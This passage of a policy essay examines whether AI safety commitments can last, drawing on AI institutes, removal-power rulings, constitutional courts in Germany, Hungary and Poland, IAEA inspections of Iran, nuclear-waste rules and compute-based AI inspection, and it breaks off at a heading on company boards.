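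Both survived a change of governing party. After Labour won the British election in July 2024, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a law that would make the voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced that law. In February 2025 Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or free speech.

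The American institute's first director left in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he also told the centre to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. It continued to test models for cyber and biological risks.

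Both bodies have arguably stayed faithful to their original purpose, since they still do the technical work that mattered most to many of their founders. Britain's narrower remit may even be closer to the original concern with catastrophe than the broader one was. The American centre's new task is harder to reconcile with its old one, because a body that defends companies from regulation abroad has a reason to find their models safe. In both countries a minister made the change with an announcement, whereas a president would need an act of Congress to change the Fed's goals.

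### A "Fed for AI"

Anton Korinek's *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence* (2021) called for an AI Control Council with independence like the Federal Reserve's. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, in which central banks and finance ministries coordinate against financial crises. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 that an independent oversight body should license the most advanced models.

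After the Slaughter ruling, Congress probably cannot create an AI agency with the independence that American proposals call for. Suppose it set up a board to license large training runs and fine companies that disobeyed, with seven members who served 14-year terms and could be dismissed only for cause. The president could still dismiss all seven on the day they took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that any further exception to the president's removal power may need a precedent from the founding era, and no independent regulator of dangerous machines existed then.

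Congress could not safely give the job to the Fed either. In another footnote, the Supreme Court declined to say that Congress could assign the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Licensing AI models would almost certainly fit that description, and might give a future president an argument against the Fed's own protection.

A separate income would not be enough to keep an agency independent either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis, gets its money from the Fed instead of the annual budget. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024, but it had already ruled that the president could remove the bureau's director at will. In February 2025 Trump's acting director told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money for the time being.

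According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. On a board with seats for both parties, a supermajority would need someone from the minority. The Service also notes that the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) relays Justice Sonia Sotomayor's point in dissent that rules on party balance lose much of their force when the president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

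The effect of vacancies depends on how Congress writes the rule. If the board has to vote to stop a dangerous model, a president can let every model through by emptying the board. If the statute forbids training above a set level of danger until a supermajority of the board approves, an empty board can approve nothing, and companies that want permission will press the president to appoint members whom the Senate will accept. Congress would have to write the level of danger into the law or let someone else update it, and it would be more tempted to repeal a ban that nobody could lift.

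A ban also needs an enforcer, and federal prosecutors answer to the president. States could help, because the Slaughter ruling concerns only federal officers. Unless its constitution forbids it, a state may still give its AI regulator fixed terms and protection from dismissal. Congress can override the state's rules, however. Congress could let others sue to enforce the federal ban. The most useful plaintiff might be a developer that obeyed the ban and was losing business to a rival that broke it.

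## Constitutional courts

A later Congress can repeal a ban written into a statute, but a constitutional rule is harder to remove. Amending most constitutions takes more than an ordinary majority, and in many countries a court can strike down later laws that conflict with the constitution. Germany has a separate constitutional court for this, while in the United States the Supreme Court does it alongside its other work.

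A constitutional court has no inspectors, and it acts only when someone with the right to sue brings a case. A commitment that relies on the court therefore needs a constitution that lasts, a court that stays independent and a willing plaintiff.

### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 constitutions that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. The paper estimates that half of all constitutions end by age 18 and only 19% reach age 50. A later book by the same researchers, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the typical lifespan at 19 years. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reports that 14 of the more than 900 constitutions written since 1789 have reached their hundredth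 year.

A constitution with a 19% chance of lasting fifty years faces an average risk of about 3.3% a year of ending, seven times the 0.45% maximum acceptable for a safety commitment. The risk varies widely by region, since constitutions last 32 years on average in Western Europe and about ten in Africa. It also seems to fall once a constitution approaches fifty.

These are the lifespans of whole constitutions, and a single clause can last for more or less time. Drafters of a new constitution often copy parts of the old one, so a clause may outlive the document it came from. A majority can also delete a clause by amendment while the rest of the constitution stays in force.

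The researchers link endurance to three traits. Inclusion means that many citizens and groups took part in making the constitution, for example through an elected assembly or a referendum. Those who took part know what it contains and have some reason to defend it. In the 2007 study, constitutions ratified by the public tended to last longer in democracies but not in dictatorships. Specificity means detail. Constitutions with longer texts lasted slightly longer, perhaps because people who can agree on details already trust each other. The researchers had expected detail to shorten a constitution's life by constraining rulers.

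Ease of amendment had one of the largest effects on how long constitutions lasted. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, while one that was one standard deviation harder to amend than average had a 13% chance. Those figures correspond to annual risks of ending of about 0.7% and 4%.

Elkins and colleagues explain this with the example of a president who reaches a constitutional limit, such as a ban on another term. He can obey the limit, amend it or throw out the whole constitution. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments in the 1990s and 2000s that let them run again, and their countries' constitutions survived. Hugo Chávez could not get an amendment through Venezuela's legislature, so he oversaw the writing of a new constitution in 1999.

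Part of the effect comes from the study's definitions. It counts a constitution as replaced only when its successor bypasses the amendment procedure, so South Korea's complete overhauls, which followed the procedure, count as survival. Most amendments are much smaller, but they add up. Norway's 1814 constitution has had 316 amendments, which turned a monarchy into a parliamentary democracy, gave women the vote and removed a ban on Jews entering the country. Few people would call that mission drift, but it means we can infer little from the constitution's age about whether any particular promise in it has lasted.

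The term limits are the worrying example for an AI clause. The constitution survived because the president could change the rule that restrained him. The details of an AI clause could also become outdated. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. A computing threshold would probably look just as odd in fifty years, so it belongs in an ordinary law.

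### Germany's court and the freedom of later generations

Germany adopted its Basic Law in 1949, after the Nazis had used legal forms to destroy the previous constitution. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government legislate without parliament, passed with the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional change. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law therefore puts some principles beyond amendment by any majority. They include human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the division of the country into states. The Federal Constitutional Court can void an amendment that violates them, though it has never done so. Nobody knows whether the clause would hold against a government that had two-thirds of the votes and was determined to break it.

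The court's best-known decision about the future concerned a 2019 climate law, which required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. The law left the cuts after 2030 to a later government order. Several people, some of them very young, complained that this violated their rights.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that Article 20a of the Basic Law requires the state to reach climate neutrality. The article obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations. The court took the temperature limit from the Act, in which parliament had adopted the Paris target of well below 2°C. Staying within that limit means the world can emit only a limited amount of additional carbon dioxide. An official advisory council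 had estimated Germany's share, and the Act would have let Germany use up most of it by 2030. The constitution would then require drastic restrictions on almost everything people do after 2030.

The judges concluded that lenient emissions limits in the present already interfered with people's future freedom. Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, compares this to a driver who has to brake harder the longer he waits. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan for the years after 2030. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions to 65% and moved the climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045.

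The complainants lost on most of their other arguments. The court refused to let two environmental associations sue as "advocates of nature". It also rejected the claim that the state was failing in its duty to protect life and health, giving parliament wide discretion and suggesting that only a plainly unsuitable plan would breach that duty. A plaintiff who asked the same court for stricter AI rules, on the ground that AI endangers lives, would probably lose because almost any serious scheme would meet that standard.

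The argument from future freedom would suit AI decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A plaintiff could argue that lax rules now would force the state to impose severe surveillance later. But the climate case relied on a target that parliament had already accepted and a quantity that experts could estimate, and AI safety has no equivalent of either.

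The climate ruling has not ended the dispute. In October 2026 four young tenants and the group Deutsche Umwelthilfe challenged a new buildings law that, they argue, allows fossil-fuel heating for decades more (Kirchner, 2026, *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*). On 30 November the environmental association BUND and others from the 2021 case filed a complaint against three more laws (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik*). A court can hold a government to a long commitment, but only if someone keeps bringing cases and paying for lawyers. Two-thirds of both chambers could also repeal Article 20a, because it is not among the principles that Article 79(3) protects.

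### Protecting the court itself

Until 2024, an ordinary majority in the German parliament could have changed most of the rules about the constitutional court. In 2019, the journalist Maximilian Steinbeis imagined how a new chancellor might use this power. The court has two panels of eight judges, called senates. His fictional government adds a third senate, fills it with its own people and gives it all the cases against the government.

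In December 2024 parliament moved many of these rules into the Basic Law. Hamenstädt, in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, lists the two senates of eight, the single twelve-year term, the retirement age of 68, the court's independence and the binding force of its rulings. In the lower house, 600 of 733 members voted for the change, and the upper house approved it the next day. Its supporters wanted to finish before the February 2025 election, in case parties hostile to the court won enough seats to block an amendment. After that election, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together held 413 of 630 seats, seven short of the two-thirds needed for an amendment.

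Parliament left the rule that judges must be elected by a two-thirds vote out of the constitution. The rule prevents any one party from choosing the judges, but it also lets a hostile third of the members keep seats empty. Parliament instead allowed the other chamber to fill a seat that stays vacant too long. An ordinary majority can still abolish the two-thirds rule, and Hamenstädt calls this the court's remaining Achilles heel.

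### Hungary and Poland

Hungary's constitutional court was among the most powerful in Europe in the 1990s, but it was vulnerable because two-thirds of the country's single-chamber parliament could rewrite the constitution. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won about 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats.

In 2010 Fidesz changed how Hungary's parliament nominated constitutional court judges, so that it no longer needed the opposition's agreement. Later that year the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay, and parliament responded by removing most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. Fidesz then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and chose the new ones. Under a new constitution, in force from 2012, citizens could no longer challenge a law unless it affected them personally. By 2013 Fidesz had appointed most of the judges.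 That year it also amended the constitution to include several measures the court had struck down, cancel the court's earlier rulings as precedents, and bar the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

The court kept sitting throughout, and almost every step followed the amendment procedure.

Poland's Law and Justice party won the 2015 election without enough seats to amend the constitution, so it had to break rules that Fidesz could rewrite. The previous parliament had elected five judges, two of them improperly early. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five, and the new majority elected five others. The constitutional tribunal held that three of the earlier five were validly elected, but Duda still refused to swear them in. Parliament then required 13 of the 15 judges to sit in important cases and made the tribunal hear cases in order of arrival,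 which would have delayed any challenge to the new government's laws. When the tribunal struck this down in March 2016, the prime minister, Beata Szydło, refused to publish the ruling in the official journal and treated it as having no legal force.

Undoing the damage has been slow in Poland. Donald Tusk's government took office in December 2023 and soon stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings too, arguing that improperly appointed judges had made the tribunal unlawful. Duda referred the government's reform laws to the tribunal instead of signing them. In December 2025 the European Union's Court of Justice found that the tribunal was not an independent and impartial court.

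Hungary has moved faster since April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz. n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026) reports that Tisza has 141 of 199 seats, again more than two-thirds. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit applies retroactively, which keeps Orbán from returning, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) notes.

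The seventeenth amendment followed in July. It removes President Tamás Sulyok, whom Magyar calls Orbán's puppet (Stan, *Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria*, 2026), and introduces an age limit for constitutional judges. Magyar wanted the court's president, Péter Polt, to leave, and the draft set the limit at Polt's age, 70. In *Hungary* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepts that the government has a mandate to repair the damage but objects that it gave the public only five days to comment. It also recalls that Fidesz lowered the retirement age for judges in 2011 to push out senior ones.

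Fidesz challenged the amendment in the constitutional court. In August the court rejected all three complaints because it had no power to decide them (Novinky's *Ústavní soud dal Magyarovi zelenou, když odmítl stížnosti Orbánovy strany* (2026)). Fidesz itself had barred the court from reviewing the content of amendments.

By late 2026, Hungary has a government that promises the rule of law and plans a new constitution, but its constitutional court is no harder to remake than it was in 2010. All five elections from 2010 to 2026 produced a two-thirds majority. A two-thirds requirement protects very little if one party can meet it in a single chamber after one election. Norway also requires two-thirds, but members must propose an amendment in one parliament, and a parliament elected later must pass it. Under that rule, Fidesz would have had to wait until it won again in 2014. An AI clause could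 use the same delay, which would give alarm time to subside and still let a lasting majority correct a mistake.

### Why anyone obeys

Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president or majority would ever obey a constitutional limit on something they badly want to do. Saying that courts enforce the limit doesn't answer the question, because judges have no army and we would still need to explain why the powerful obey them.

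One of his answers is coordination. People who disagree about almost everything still gain from having a settled way to end disputes, much as drivers gain from all keeping to one side of the road. A group that loses a case may accept the result because fighting over who decides would harm it more than the loss. Elkins and colleagues add that a written rule helps citizens agree on what counts as a violation, so they know when to resist together.

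Reputation and repeated dealing can also protect a court. A party that expects to lose power one day has a reason to leave the courts alone while it governs, so that its opponents will do the same. Fidesz behaved as if it would not need the court's protection, and for sixteen years it didn't. If Magyar's successors also assume that each new majority may remake the court, repeated dealing will weaken the court further, because each side will expect the other to remake it.

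Levinson also argues that people defend rules when they have invested skill and money that they would lose if the rules changed. Homeowners organise to protect the tax relief on their mortgages, and pressure groups that have learned to win in court defend the power of judges.

Levinson thinks institutions have an advantage over policies. A court decides many questions, and nobody can predict all the results, so a group that loses today may expect to win later on something it cares about more. That is a good reason to give an AI commitment to a court that people already need for other purposes. A body that only restrained AI developers would have fewer supporters. But the court's popularity may not protect the AI commitment, because judges who want the court to stay popular may interpret an unpopular AI clause narrowly.

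Josh Chafetz replied that Levinson leaves out morality, and that some people obey a constitution because they think they ought to. This sense of duty is surely part of the explanation, but it is hard to rely on for fifty years.

An AI clause, like an AI regulator, would start with hardly any organised defenders. It would protect everyone a little, including people not yet born, while the developers, investors and customers it restrained would know exactly what it cost them. Established environmental associations backed the climate plaintiffs. Drafters could try to create a similar group by requiring developers to buy insurance and hire accredited evaluators, since insurers and evaluators would lose business if the clause were removed. But Levinson's example of emissions trading is a warning, because companies that hold permits to pollute defend the trading system and often want it to grow.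 Companies with permits to train large models would likewise defend the permits, and would probably lobby for more.

### An AI clause in court

Constitutional rulings on AI have so far mostly concerned how the state uses it. In 2023 Germany's constitutional court struck down two state laws on automated analysis of police data because they allowed serious intrusions without requiring enough suspicion. In 2024 Colombia's constitutional court let stand the decision of a judge who had consulted ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's treatment, but asked for guidelines on judges' use of AI.

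Constitutional language can also protect developers from regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is an ordinary statute, but it uses the test American courts apply to restrictions on fundamental rights. The state must show that a restriction on the lawful use of computing is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a constitution contained that test, a court might strike down a safety law that another clause was meant to protect.

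A national court also has no authority over laboratories abroad. The German judges faced this problem with climate change, which Germany cannot stop alone. They held that the state may not excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions and must seek international agreement. This reasoning is weaker for AI, because a country that cuts its emissions reduces warming a little, whereas one that bans a dangerous model may gain almost nothing if developers build the same model elsewhere.

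Judges would also depend on experts. In the climate case, they could use figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states how uncertain its estimates are, but they still declined to treat Germany's carbon budget as an exact limit. AI researchers disagree far more about how likely a catastrophe is, and many who know the newest models work for the companies that a ruling would bind.

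The meaning of a clause can change even if nobody amends it. No one in 1949 thought that the freedoms in Germany's Basic Law limited carbon emissions in 2030, but judges later ruled that they did, which helped future generations. Other judges could as easily decide that an old AI clause does not cover a new kind of system, and a long-standing precedent might not stop them. The US Supreme Court has just overruled one that had stood for 91 years. If the clause stated its purpose, which the ban on usury did not, a narrow interpretation would be harder to defend.

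Courts are also slow. In July 2023 the German court stopped parliament from voting on a heating law, after a member complained that he had too little time to study it. The court rejected his complaint in July 2026, by which time n-tv's *Verfassungsklage wegen Beratungszeit für Heizungsgesetz gescheitert* (2026) was calling the law the former heating law. The interim order took days, but the final ruling took three years, long enough for several generations of AI models. Delay does less harm to a ban that holds until a regulator lifts it, because the developer has to wait while the court decides. If the clause only lets citizens sue to stop a project, the developer may have finished before the case is heard.

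## Nuclear inspectors and nuclear waste authorities

An inspectorate can investigate without waiting for someone to bring a case, as a court must. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded by governments in 1957, has sent inspectors into its members' nuclear plants for more than sixty years. Most proposals for an international AI inspectorate start from its example. Nuclear waste authorities have to plan for a time when nobody remembers them, because some of the waste they bury will stay dangerous for over 10,000 years.

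### Declarations, inspections and referral

The agency carries out most of its inspections under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Almost every state belongs to the treaty, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may have civil nuclear technology if they let the IAEA check that none of the material goes into bombs.

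A member first declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the member's records, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Their agreed unit is the "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

If the state's account is not credible, the agency's board of 35 governments can find it in non-compliance, which the board must then report to the UN Security Council. The agency can discover and publicise a breach, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, and any of its five permanent members, all nuclear powers, can veto them.

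For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked what states chose to declare. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors visited regularly. They learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information, but member states may choose whether to sign it.

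### End dates and exits

The NPT originally had a 25-year term. In 1995 its members had to either make it permanent or extend it for one or more fixed periods. On 11 May they made it permanent without a vote. By doing so, the states without nuclear weapons gave up the threat to let the treaty lapse, which had been strong leverage, and many of them think the nuclear powers have done too little in return. But a second 25-year term would have run out in 2020, when relations between the nuclear powers were already poor.

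New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, took effect in February 2011 for a ten-year term. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. The two governments could extend it only once, by up to five years, and they did so in 2021, two days before it was due to expire. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

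The end date meant that the two presidents could let the agreement lapse by doing nothing, though it did not cause the quarrel between their countries. By contrast, a government that wants to leave the NPT has to do so openly.

Leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is fairly easy because a member needs nobody's consent. It must give three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It gave notice on 12 March 1993 and suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors.

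That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it would be out of the treaty the next day, because it had served all but one day of its withdrawal notice in 1993. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February. The Council did little until North Korea tested missiles and then, in October 2006, its first nuclear device.

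One departure in more than 8,000 country-years of membership is a hazard rate of about 0.01% a year, even lower than the suspiciously low figure for old universities. But most members never wanted a bomb, and the treaty has a much worse record with those that did. Iraq and Libya both secretly broke their promises while members.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran is still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but has stopped most inspections. It has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and on 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

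The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes much of what followed. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for bringing inspectors back, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November the agency's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026 and halted inspections again. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and again in the autumn, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

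Before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. About 42 kg of that material is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten. It is unclear how much has survived, though the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site (Murphy (2026), *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

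Iran told the IAEA in February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, says holding Iran responsible means blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The IAEA replies that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement and that no technical obstacle now prevents inspections.

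Iran's conduct before the war weakens its case, but the complaint has some merit. Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. A state that shows inspectors where its material is may reasonably fear that its enemies will learn its location too. Governments would have the same fear about declaring their largest data centres.

The board was slow to use its powers. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists five board meetings at which members put off the compulsory report to the Security Council, hoping Iran would cooperate. The board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding. The Council met in October, but AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, because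 Russia and China can veto sanctions. In late November a senior Iranian member of parliament said Iran had drafted several bills to leave the NPT and was waiting for its leaders to decide (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026).

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a penalty that no country could veto. When the Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions on Iran under the deal, it agreed that they would return 30 days after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and Russia and China could not block it, though they dispute that it was lawful. An AI treaty could do the same with advanced chips, so that a country that shuts out inspectors loses its supply unless the other members vote to continue it.

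The International Atomic Energy Agency has remained faithful to its purpose, at least judging by its reports, in which it states plainly what it can no longer verify. But it lacks the power to make Iran admit its inspectors.

### How international organisations end

The IAEA is nearly seventy, which is old for an intergovernmental organisation. States founded 561 such organisations between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating.

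The risk of an organisation ending has varied widely by decade. About 29% of existing organisations ended in the 1940s, 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s. These are hazard rates of about 3.4%, 0.5% and 2% a year, so even in the 1980s the rate was slightly above the 0.45% limit for a fifty-year commitment. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes in *What Kills International Organizations?* that outside shocks are a leading cause of these endings.

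The outlook for the IAEA is better than these averages suggest. Organisations with worldwide membership have lasted much longer than regional ones, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major bodies that have died since 1815. Nearly half of all endings were mergers or replacements, so another body often took over at least part of the work. Technical organisations have also fared better than security ones. An AI inspectorate would use technical methods, but governments would probably treat it as a security body.

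An institution can also survive without doing much. Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined international economic organisations and counted one as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress on its stated goals. About 52% were alive, 10% were dead, and the other 38% were what she calls zombies, which keep their offices open but achieve little. She attributes much of the difference to whether an organisation can attract good staff and let them act on their own judgement. Her figures may not apply to inspectorates, but the point about staff surely does. An AI agency that lost its best people to the companies it inspected could become a zombie even if it kept meeting regularly.

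### A hundred years of credit

American rules on nuclear waste explicitly limit how long a site's safety case may rely on institutions. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency set standards for burying spent fuel and other long-lived waste, which require a site to contain almost all of the waste for 10,000 years. One of the rules, 40 CFR 191.14 (*Assurance requirements*), requires operators to keep up "active institutional controls", such as guards, maintenance and monitoring, for as long as is practicable. But the calculation showing that a site is safe may not count on these controls for more than 100 years after disposal.

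Under the limit, designers cannot rely on guards after year 100, so the rock and the engineering have to contain the waste without them. The limit is not a prediction that the guards will leave then. If designers could assume permanent guards, they could choose a cheaper, leakier site and leave later generations to pay for the guarding. Relying on guards would also be risky, because even at the universities' hazard rate of 0.02% a year, an institution would have only about a 14% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

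Markers, archives and land records need fewer people, and regulators trust them for somewhat longer. A companion rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Passive institutional controls*, lets an operator claim credit for them for up to several hundred years if it can show that people will still understand them. The operator may never assume that they will keep out every intruder, such as a crew drilling for oil.

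A similar limit would be useful for AI. A company that holds a model too dangerous to release has to protect its weights for as long as the model remains dangerous. A regulator could let the company's safety case rely on its present policies and security team for five years. Two of the three AI commitments described at the start didn't last that long. After five years, the company would have to show that something else keeps the model harmless. Unlike plutonium, the weights can be deleted, but this works only if the company can find every copy and nobody else has learned to build the same model.

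### Priests and archives

In a 1984 report for the American waste programme, the linguist Thomas Sebeok suggested how to keep a warning understandable for 10,000 years. He doubted that any language or symbol would remain clear for so long, so he proposed a relay in which each message would include a request to rewrite it after about 250 years in whatever form people then understood. An "atomic priesthood" of physicists, linguists and other experts, who would choose their own successors, would preserve the truth about the site. Everyone else would learn rituals and legends that made them afraid to go there.

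Critics disliked both the secrecy and the deception. Susan Garfield, who wrote in 1994 for the Nuclear Guardianship movement, wanted citizens to watch over the waste openly, with full knowledge of what it was. If only one group knows the truth, it can exploit everyone else's fear, and the knowledge is lost if the group dies out. Legends of a curse might also attract treasure hunters, as Egyptian tombs have.

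The relay's more basic weakness is that it needs about forty successful handovers in a row. If each had a 95% chance of success, all forty would succeed only 13% of the time. The record of real religious houses is also discouraging, since the Benedictine foundations lasted 463 years on average, less than two stages of the relay.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, whose members are mostly rich countries, later gave more practical advice in *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory Across Generations* (2019). The report recommends combining many partly independent methods, including archives in several places, markers at the site, a short summary that many institutions hold, and continued local involvement. Some of these depend on each generation teaching the next, while others can directly inform readers far in the future.

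Suppose five such means each have a 30% chance of lasting 500 years. If they fail independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one survives. If there is also a 20% chance of a war or collapse that destroys all five, the figure falls to 67%. A sixth archive in the same country would therefore help less than one on another continent.

This approach suits AI companies' promises and test results, but not all the information worth keeping about a dangerous model. Few people will ever want a drum of nuclear waste, whereas a precise account of how someone built a forbidden model could help others build it again.

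### What an AI inspector could count

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Only a few companies can make them, and a large cluster uses as much electricity as a town. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 H100s would take three months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Inspectors with sales records, power bills and access to the building could probably find such a run.

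However, the threshold may not mean much in ten years. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that continued for ten years, one chip could do what 32,000 do now. The trend may well slow down. Uranium inspectors do not have this problem, because a bomb will need about as much uranium in 2036 as it does today.

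Software is also harder to keep track of. An inventory can reveal that uranium has been stolen, but not that a model's weights have been copied, because copying leaves the original untouched. Uranium left traces at undeclared Iranian sites for years, while a company can wipe the machines it used for training. The same chips can train a forbidden model and serve ordinary customers, so inspectors would need to know what the chips computed as well as where they were. Developers will hesitate to share that information with inspectors who might later work for a competitor.

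Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) offers a partial solution. Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they were processing, and the developer would keep a log of its training. Inspectors would rerun small parts of the logged training and check that the results matched the fingerprints. They would also need a register of chip owners. The method could catch large secret training runs, but not small ones, and it would not reveal what someone did with a stolen copy of a model.

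### Proposals for an AI agency

OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea the following month. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, published that year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Its members would refuse to trade AI products, or the chips needed to make them, with countries that failed certification. This would need fewer international inspectors, but it would depend on each government supervising its own companies honestly. The UN General Assembly has since created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, neither of which has the power to inspect.

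Such proposals tend to copy the NPT's inspections but not the bargain behind them. Most members accepted inspection in return for civil nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours were not building weapons, and few were close to having the weapons they renounced. The leading AI countries would have to accept limits on something they already have and are racing to improve. Even the NPT did not impose such limits on the nuclear powers, and it leaves their arsenals outside inspection.

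The United States and China would have to agree first, and so far they have put little in writing. Axios reported that the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

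Two years earlier, the American and Chinese governments had both published President Biden's agreement with Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No inspectors check that promise either, but outsiders can at least quote it. The Shenzhen agreement has no public wording that defines which decisions it covers or what counts as taking part in them, so even an inspector with full access would not know what to check.

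## The boards above Ben and Jerry's and OpenAI

Until governments agree on verifiable limits, most of the promises that restrain AI developers will be the developers' own. An ordinary company is poorly placed to keep such a promise, because its shareholders elect the directors and can replace any who put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to solve this by giving authority over the business to people whom investors don't control. According to Fried and Reiter, only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben and Jerry's, had used such people as a check on investors whose interests clearly conflicted with the mission.

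### Permission to put a mission first

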